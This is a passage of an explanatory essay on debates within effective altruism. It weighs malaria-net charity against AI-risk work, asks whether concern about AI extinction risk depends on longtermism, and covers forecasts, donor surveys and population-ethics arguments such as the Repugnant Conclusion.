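Lifland then calculated, as such people would, that saving 200,000 of the roughly eight billion people alive is worth as much as lowering the chance of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, even if future generations count for nothing. If EA's work on AI has changed the risk by more than that in either direction, the effect outweighs the good done by all the nets. Several items on Alexander's list could have increased the risk. Researchers with ties to EA helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and was widely seen as the breakthrough behind ChatGPT. Effective altruists also helped found Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Lifland noted that people in AI safety disagree about whether either was beneficial. He thought it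 more likely than not that EA had done good.

Another Forum user, titotal, complained that the post was one-sided because it listed small benefits, such as livelier forecasting websites, but left out EA's part in getting OpenAI started, the cult-like groups on the movement's fringes and reports of sexual harassment. titotal also said that many donors would still have given without EA, and that a movement devoted purely to GiveWell's kind of charity might have saved more lives. Other users argued over whether Alexander's AI entries were achievements or only records of effective altruists gaining power. One user thought 3 of the 11 only recorded gains in power, and another thought 8 did.

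Ben West, replying to Lifland in Pablo's thread, read Alexander as arguing from his critics' premises. On this reading, even someone who cares about people alive today and thinks little of AI risk should conclude that EA does good. West saw nothing wrong with that. Lifland replied that reframing a movement's arguments for outsiders can be fine, but Alexander's case depended on a claim that most of EA's influential figures might reject, and the post went too far for his taste. Both men thought a caveat would have made it clearer. Malaria nets are the best defence of the movement for people who think its AI work is harmless nonsense, but they count for much less with people who take AI risk seriously, because on that view the AI work could have done far more good than the nets, or far more harm.

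Alexander did withdraw one sentence, in which he had written that he wasn't sure EA's failures cancelled out "the effect of saving one life, let alone 200,000". On 4 December he added it to his blog's *Mistakes* page, where he accepted that destroying $5 billion to $10 billion is very bad at any exchange rate between money and lives, and that fraud also damages trust. American regulators typically value preventing a death at around $10 million, which would make the loss equivalent to 500 to 1,000 lives. At $5,000 per life, it would be equivalent to one to two million, several times everything on Alexander's list. But the $5,000 rate is relevant only if the money would otherwise have gone to malaria charities, and FTX's customers had no such plans. The 200,000 lives therefore probably still outweigh the direct financial loss, but by less than Alexander first implied.

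### Why not keep the nets and drop the label?

The critic quoted in the 2022 essay, deBoer, had also returned to the subject in *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0*, which compares EA to the street swindle in which a pea moves between shells. He repeats his 2022 complaint that EA shares its good parts with others and that what sets it apart isn't good, but he now has Bankman-Fried as an example. He says any movement can attract swindlers, but EA recruits them by rewarding people for being dazzling and strange. He also complains that MacAskill spent $10 million promoting his book. At $5,500 per life, that money would have saved about 1,800 people.

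deBoer then asks Alexander why he doesn't keep the charitable work and throw out the rest. This turns the tower argument against the movement, since deBoer is happy to fall back on the more basic assumptions but sees no reason to stay with the movement. When readers told him to ignore the weirdos, he answered that the weirdos are the movement and will decide where it goes. He would rather promote evidence-based giving through existing charities.

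Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games* with a three-part definition of EA that most people don't meet. First, effective altruists aim to give a fixed and considered share of their income, or take a job in a charitable field. Second, they think about where help does most good as seriously as a hedge fund manager thinks about stocks. Third, they do these things instead of writing essays about how obvious they are. He guesses that under a tenth of people do the first, under a tenth of those do the second, and under a tenth of the people who would endorse both follow through, which leaves fewer than one person in a thousand. The numbers are invented, but his point that an aim can be widely shared and seldom acted on doesn't depend on their accuracy.

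This answers the charge of banality, but someone could fit the whole definition without ever meeting another effective altruist. Alexander defends the community by comparing it to Alcoholics Anonymous. Many alcoholics want to stop drinking, but only some join a group that helps them do it. He admits that he probably wouldn't give much if he hadn't taken the pledge, because there is always something else to spend the money on. Every year he plans to research charities himself, but in late December he finds that he hasn't and gives to whichever one GiveWell ranks first. He also calls himself a terrible vegetarian and says he eats less meat mainly because his EA friends don't serve it.

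This is Alexander's strongest argument for the movement, because it gives people who already accept the idea a reason to join. But it is a causal claim, and his main evidence is his own life. The writer Lyman Stone tried a broader test, which Alexander discusses in *Contra Stone On EA*. Stone found that Google searches for EA were concentrated around San Francisco and Boston, and that people there gave only slightly more to charity than average. The test could hardly have found a large difference, even if EA does make its members give more. If 5,000 people in a metropolitan area of five million each gave an extra tenth of an average income, total giving there would rise by 0.01% of the area's income, which is too little to notice. So the comparison with Alcoholics Anonymous is plausible but not well tested. It also supports only the parts of EA that help people keep their promises, such as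 Giving What We Can, and deBoer could accept those and still want the rest gone.

Alexander concedes that the word "EA" covers both a philosophy and a social group. Bill Gates follows the philosophy but doesn't mix with the group, and Alexander can't say clearly whether that makes Gates an effective altruist. He thinks every movement has this problem. EA organisations share staff, money and conferences, so people will need a name for them.

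He also noticed a possible double standard. He wanted people to judge EA by its successes, yet he usually judges modern anti-racism by its smaller failures, even though anti-racism ended slavery and segregation. He tentatively proposed asking what a movement would do with a little more support. This is a better test than the list he had published the day before, because the 200,000 lives are already saved whatever anyone decides now. He thought EA passed, since an extra malaria net did almost as much good in 2023 as in 2013 and the world still had perhaps a thousand AI safety researchers at most. But the answer depends on which part of EA receives the support.

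### Which floors does the movement occupy now?

Donors have lately favoured the lower floors of Alexander's tower. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants for 2025 and over $400 million more by the middle of 2026. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, directed just over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, a record for the organisation and an increase of more than 50%. On 23 July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a gift of $1 billion to GiveWell alone. Forum users responding to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* debated whether so much money should go through one evaluator, and suggested funding others that measure well-being differently.

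Earlier figures show the same trend, though less strongly. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* calculated that between 2022 and 2024 grants fell by 9% for global health, 13% for long-term and existential risks, and 23% for animal welfare. Funding for global health therefore rose relative to the other two. The post's 2025 numbers are less reliable, because funders publish their grants at different times and a single correction for GiveWell added $155 million.

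Other funders work almost entirely on the top floor of the tower. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the share for AI at 86%, or about $29 million. GiveWell committed twelve times the fund's budget that year. Ordinary donors also seldom fund AI work without knowing it. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) reports that groups raising money for effective charities mostly leave pandemics and AI risks to specialist grantmakers, with Founders Pledge as the exception. If bed nets are protecting the AI work, they do it by improving its reputation, since money given for nets is still spent on nets.

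People in the movement have moved up the tower. In 2015, global health and poverty was clearly the top cause among respondents to the community's regular survey. By 2022, global poverty and AI risk were the two highest-rated causes in the *EA Survey*. In the 2024 round, which about 1,850 people answered, the two were level on average, but 35% called AI risk a top priority, compared with 30% for global health. Animal welfare had also risen, and 21% called it a top priority.

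Respondents who described themselves as less engaged would give 46% of EA's resources to people alive now or soon and 30% to longtermist causes, while highly engaged respondents would give 30% and 39%. This partly supports deBoer, since the people most likely to run EA's organisations lean towards the causes he dislikes. But even they would put about three-fifths of the resources into something other than longtermism, so the weirdos aren't the whole movement. Respondents also tended to say that they had learned a lot from effective altruists who favour other causes, which fits Alexander's picture of a coalition better than the idea that the movement is a front.

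Career advice has shifted furthest. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the transition to advanced AI go well. The imagined critic of 2022 had said that EA was replacing the pledge with a search for altruistic careers, and the best-known organisation in that search now prioritises one cause. Alexander's test of a little more support therefore has different results for different people. A donor who sends $6,000 to GiveWell's top charities supports the lower floors of his tower and can ignore the argument about AI. But a graduate who plans a career around 80,000 Hours' advice mostly supports the top floor, and the lives saved by malaria nets don't show whether that is a good use of forty years.

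## Does concern about AI risk depend on longtermism?

Critics of effective altruism often reject AI risk and longtermism together, as if one depended on the other. Alexander had tried to separate them in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, posted on the EA Forum on 6 April 2022, more than four months before the tower essay. He complained that effective altruists introduced AI risk by asking people to value their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves. He thought the case could be made more directly, because AI whose goals conflict with ours might kill "you and everyone you know", and on the forecasts of the time this could happen to anyone under about 50. People can care about that without any view on distant generations.

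Alexander made the same point about pandemics and nuclear war, because most projects in those fields aim to prevent disasters within 10 to 30 years. He thought philosophers who were longtermists should say so, but he preferred to talk to everyone else about existential risk, so that the argument would be about whether the danger was real.

### Two calculations

Alexander also claimed that longtermists and "thoughtful short-termists" would rarely choose different projects. He allowed a few exceptions, such as raising economic growth by a tiny amount that compounds over centuries. To show how the two might disagree about extinction, he had to invent a case in which a donor can either spare one billion people from poverty with certainty or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people alive. If poverty is 10% as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives.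 Someone who counts only the living should therefore be indifferent, but a longtermist would strongly prefer to remove the risk of war for the sake of later generations. Nobody can lift a billion people out of poverty with certainty, and Alexander admitted that he included that option to make the numbers work.

His second calculation is closer to a real decision. If seven billion people are at risk, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 7,000 lives on average. Charities like those GiveWell recommends could save that many for about $30 million. A donor who ignores future people should prefer the extinction project only if $30 million buys more than a one-in-a-million reduction. Alexander thought it would probably buy much more, but he doubted that anyone could reliably calculate chances that small.

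The smaller the risk, the larger the share of it that $30 million has to remove to break even. That share is one part in 100,000 if AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and one part in 1,000 if the chance is 0.1%.

### What do forecasters expect now?

Alexander took his dates from Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, which gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Those figures are now outdated, and in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander puts current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had estimated how much computation training a human-level AI would take and how soon developers could afford it. She was close on spending and chip prices, but assumed better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. When John Crox put measured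 growth rates into an updated version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Eli Lifland, forecasts a narrower milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates had moved slightly earlier again by the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of reaching the milestone by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. These forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible.

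If such dates are right, Alexander's warning applies to many people in their seventies as well as to those under 50. But the dates concern what AI will be able to do, not how likely it is to kill anyone. One commenter on Alexander's 2022 post, who taught introductory EA courses, showed students how much that likelihood matters by converting it into deaths per year. A 10% risk over a century is equivalent to about seven million deaths a year. A 1% risk is equivalent to 700,000, which the commenter considered as important as malaria, and a 0.1% risk to 70,000, which would no longer justify as much spending as more likely dangers.

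### Is AI still the best buy if only the living count?

Lifland was suspicious of an argument that led to the same priority whether or not future people mattered. In August 2022, he tested it in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* by estimating the cost of saving one present life, or its equivalent, in several ways.

| Type of work | Cost per present life saved |
|---|---|
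| Reducing AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Reducing extinction risk from pandemics | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| GiveWell-style global health | $4,500 |

For AI, Lifland used an estimate by 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year could reduce the risk by 1%. He assumed 30 years of spending, or $3 billion, and a 10% risk of extinction, which he took from the philosopher Toby Ord. Lowering the risk from 10% to 9.9% would save, on average, eight million of the world's eight billion people, at a cost of $375 each.

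The other figures are just as rough. For pandemics, Lifland started from a published estimate of about $104,000 per life, which its authors called conservative, and divided it by 100. He said he assumed nuclear risk was equally easy to reduce, but he divided the nuclear estimate by only 10. If he had divided both by 100, preventing nuclear war would have cost $125 per life and ranked first. He warned that many of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100, and concluded that people who ignore future generations have no clear reason to make preventing extinction their top priority.

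Alexander replied that AI still ranked first in Lifland's own table, with only animal welfare close behind, and that many people reject animal welfare as a cause because they don't care about animals. He doubted that anyone choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages would consult such a calculation. He may be right about most people, but his reply doesn't help a donor who cares about chickens, or one who doubts the $375 figure.

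Two commenters gave good reasons to doubt this. One, who had written about the question for 80,000 Hours, expected the world to spend at least tens of billions of dollars on existential risks over the coming decades, and guessed that extra donations would do a tenth to a hundredth as much good as the first billion. That would raise Lifland's figure to between $3,750 and $37,500 per life, with GiveWell's $4,500 near the bottom of the range. The other pointed out that many people now alive will have died by 2090, so a catastrophe then would kill far fewer than eight billion of them. An earlier date for AI weakens the second objection but not the first.

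Even at the highest of these costs per life, the spending would be good value for a government. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Lifland discusses, had argued that the United States could justify spending on existential risk by the American lives it would save. Americans are about 4% of humanity, so $37,500 per life worldwide is roughly $900,000 per American life, well below the figure of about $10 million that regulators use. Lifland accepted that such spending could pass a government's cost-benefit test, but thought effective altruists should compare it with the best charities in the world. So a country can take AI risk seriously without longtermism, but it is much less certain that a donor who ignores future people should choose AI over malaria nets.

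In his exchange with Lifland, Alexander said his own longtermism came down to a feeling that human extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with many billions of deaths. Lifland pointed out that the April post hadn't mentioned this. He thought it was somewhat dishonest to recruit people by appealing to the danger to themselves if the recruiter's own priorities depended on more than that danger.

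### Where the two views come apart

Several commenters on the April post looked for practical disagreements between longtermists and people who count only present lives. The clearest concerned disasters with survivors. Suppose a war or pandemic is going to kill 99% of humanity, and a refuge could keep a few thousand people alive to rebuild. Someone who counts only present lives would value the refuge for saving those few thousand, and may find cheaper ways to save as many. A longtermist would also count everyone who could live afterward. William MacAskill estimates that there would be 50 quadrillion future people if humanity kept its present numbers for 500 million years. The disagreement affects how donors should prepare for pandemics, but it matters less for AI, because a hostile AI would be more likely than a virus to kill everyone.

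For AI, longtermists and people who care only about the living are more likely to disagree about when to take a risk. One commenter imagined a system that would almost certainly be wonderful but had a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everybody, and supposed that waiting a century would make it a thousand times safer. People who care only about the living would switch it on now, because most people alive today would be dead in a century, while a longtermist would wait. The commenter admitted that nobody can estimate odds like one in a trillion, but the disagreement doesn't depend on that figure.

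MacAskill had a similar worry. Replying to Alexander on the Forum, he agreed that global catastrophes would deserve far more attention even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he called any agreement between that view and longtermism "very fragile", and preferred promoting goals to promoting means. If campaigners tell people to eat less meat for their health, some will replace beef with chicken, and more animals will suffer because chickens are so much smaller. Similarly, people who learn about AI only as a threat to themselves may decide that its benefits to them are worth the risk and try to speed it up. They might also lose interest if AI progress stalled, instead of moving on to the next danger. MacAskill also worried that AI could obey its makers but lock in bad values, which could happen without killing anyone now alive.

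This is a better case for longtermism than the invented choice between poverty and war, because it concerns decisions that people will actually face. But it doesn't refute Alexander's point about persuasion. MacAskill guessed that the weaker form of longtermism might appeal to the public more than existential risk did.

*Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024), reports three pilot surveys that tested such guesses. In the first, about 1,400 American adults rated causes described in more moderate or more controversial terms. In the second, about 2,100 Americans saw the names of ideas such as longtermism and existential risk reduction, descriptions of them, or both. Longtermism did poorly in all three versions, and more people chose it as their least favourite idea than any other.

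The third survey asked about 1,200 British adults to rate names presented with descriptions. On a seven-point scale, AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. The researchers estimated that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism. This supports Alexander's advice to leave longtermism out of the introduction, but the researchers didn't test his blunt version, that AI might kill you and everyone you know. In the first survey, controversial descriptions were generally less popular, including those of AI, which mentioned human extinction. The researchers also warned that different wording could change the results. They described longtermism abstractly, referring to effects "hundreds or thousands of years away", but its average was still above the middle of the scale.

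### From World A to the Repugnant Conclusion

Alexander returned to the question on 23 August 2022 in *Book Review: What We Owe The Future*, his review of MacAskill's book. He still thought that longtermism rarely gave different answers from near-termism. He inferred that MacAskill disagreed, since there would otherwise have been little reason to write the book, but said he hadn't learned from it which everyday questions the two views answered differently.

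Alexander accepted part of the moral argument for longtermism. MacAskill imagines a hiker who drops a glass bottle on a trail where a child will later cut herself on the pieces. Most people think the hiker should clean up the glass even if the child won't be born for many years. This shows that we can wrong people who don't exist yet, but not that it is good to bring more happy people into existence. Alexander rejected that further claim because of the conclusions it leads to.

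His version of the argument uses a happiness scale on which 100 is the best possible life and 0 is a life that the person living it doesn't mind losing. World A has five billion people at 100. World B adds another five billion at 80, who take nothing from the first group, so B seems better. World C has ten billion people, all at 95. C is more equal than B and has a higher average, 95 instead of 90, so it seems better again. The philosopher can then repeat the process with 20 billion people at 90, 40 billion at 85 and so on, down to the Repugnant Conclusion that Hoel had used against effective altruism.

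Alexander ends with a trillion people with a happiness of 0.01 each, which is too few people. Every step raises total happiness, and World A already has 500 billion units of it, while this final world has only 10 billion. It would need more than 50 trillion people, though correcting the figure doesn't make the conclusion more attractive.

MacAskill accepts that a good theory may lead to the repugnant conclusion, and he was one of 29 philosophers who signed a statement saying that this isn't a decisive reason to reject a theory. Alexander rejected the conclusion and wrote, "Just don't create new people!" He suggested that creating people with positive but below-average lives was neutral or slightly bad. If someone proved that this also led to a terrible conclusion, he would change his principles again, or stay in World A and refuse the first trade.

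A reader soon pointed out that somebody will always be below average, so humanity would die out if everyone obeyed Alexander's rule. The reader also cited a proof that any consistent theory of this kind must accept at least one unwelcome result: accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, sometimes preferring to add a few miserable people rather than many mildly happy ones, preferring an unequal world with lower average happiness, or giving no value to helping anyone except the worst off. In his follow-up post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander dropped the rule about averages. He now held that creating lives below zero is wrong and creating happy ones is morally neutral.

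On that view, creating happy people isn't good in itself, so the trillions who would never be born can't be what makes extinction so terrible. Alexander has to rely on the deaths of people now alive, which makes Lifland's estimates more important to him. But he also likes the idea of a glorious galactic civilisation, and says he would like it as much with only five thousand humans in it. Someone who shares that preference can consider extinction worse than those deaths alone, because it would also end everything humanity might achieve, however many people would have been there to enjoy it.

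### Can anyone get off the train?

Effective altruists call this kind of escalating argument the train to Crazy Town, or the crazy train, because each stop is a stranger conclusion and passengers have to decide where to get off. Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, raised the comparison in response to the review. Scott Alexander denied that he was getting off. He believes in AI risk because he thinks it is going to happen, and he will follow the evidence even to a crazy conclusion. Whether animals suffer is also a question of fact, and he already thinks suffering is wrong. But the view that potential people count as much as real ones is a moral view he doesn't share, and no fact requires him to accept it.

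Peter McLaughlin doubted that anyone can leave the train so easily. His October 2022 Forum essay, *Getting on a different train*, draws on an argument by the economist Tyler Cowen. In the argument, option A is better than option B in every way except, perhaps, the total amount of well-being. If more and more well-being is added to B, either B eventually wins, however bad it is in other respects, or extra well-being comes to count for almost nothing. Effective altruists dislike the first result and can't easily accept the second, because they think helping a million people matters much more than helping a thousand. McLaughlin responds by denying that every pair of options can be ranked. He thinks utilitarian reasoning works well in some settings and fails in others, and that insisting on a line between them can be principled even if no principle determines exactly where it belongs.

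A donor choosing between malaria nets and vitamin A is comparing lives with lives, so she doesn't need a theory that ranks every possible world. She can also stop before World B on principle, by denying that extra happy people make a world better. Alexander's way of stopping is less secure, because he also claims the right to refuse the first step of an argument whenever he dislikes its conclusion. A reader who dislikes giving away 10% of her income could reject the Drowning Child argument the same way. He can answer only that his horror at the Repugnant Conclusion is stronger than his confidence in the steps leading to it, and that most people's reluctance to give isn't stronger than their confidence in the Drowning Child argument.

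In a 2023 reply to deBoer on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that people who do serious calculations find, "under lots of assumptions", that reducing existential risk comes out ahead. They can avoid this conclusion with other assumptions or methods, but he thought that anyone who had never been tempted by it hadn't tried the analysis. He knew donors who had spent ten hours on a spreadsheet comparing AI with malaria, given up and donated to both.

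This seems to undermine the tower, because the habit of calculating that people learn on the lower floors pushes them towards the higher ones. But Lifland's table shows that calculation can lead donors to AI risk even if they count no future people, and that they can resist that conclusion by disputing a number. If $3 billion would remove a thousandth of the AI risk instead of a hundredth, the cost per life saved rises from $375 to $3,750, and the advantage over GiveWell's charities nearly disappears.

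Concern about AI risk therefore doesn't have to depend on longtermism. It can follow from the belief that people alive today matter, a forecast that AI may kill them, and a judgement that money or work can make this less likely. Someone who thinks longtermism is an excuse for ignoring people today would still have to dispute the forecast or the judgement to reject this argument. Without longtermism, however, the case is more sensitive to the evidence. One commenter on the April post observed that a longtermist would still rank AI at or near the top of their priorities if its chance of causing extinction within 30 years were only one in a thousand, but that this is much less clear for people who discount the future.
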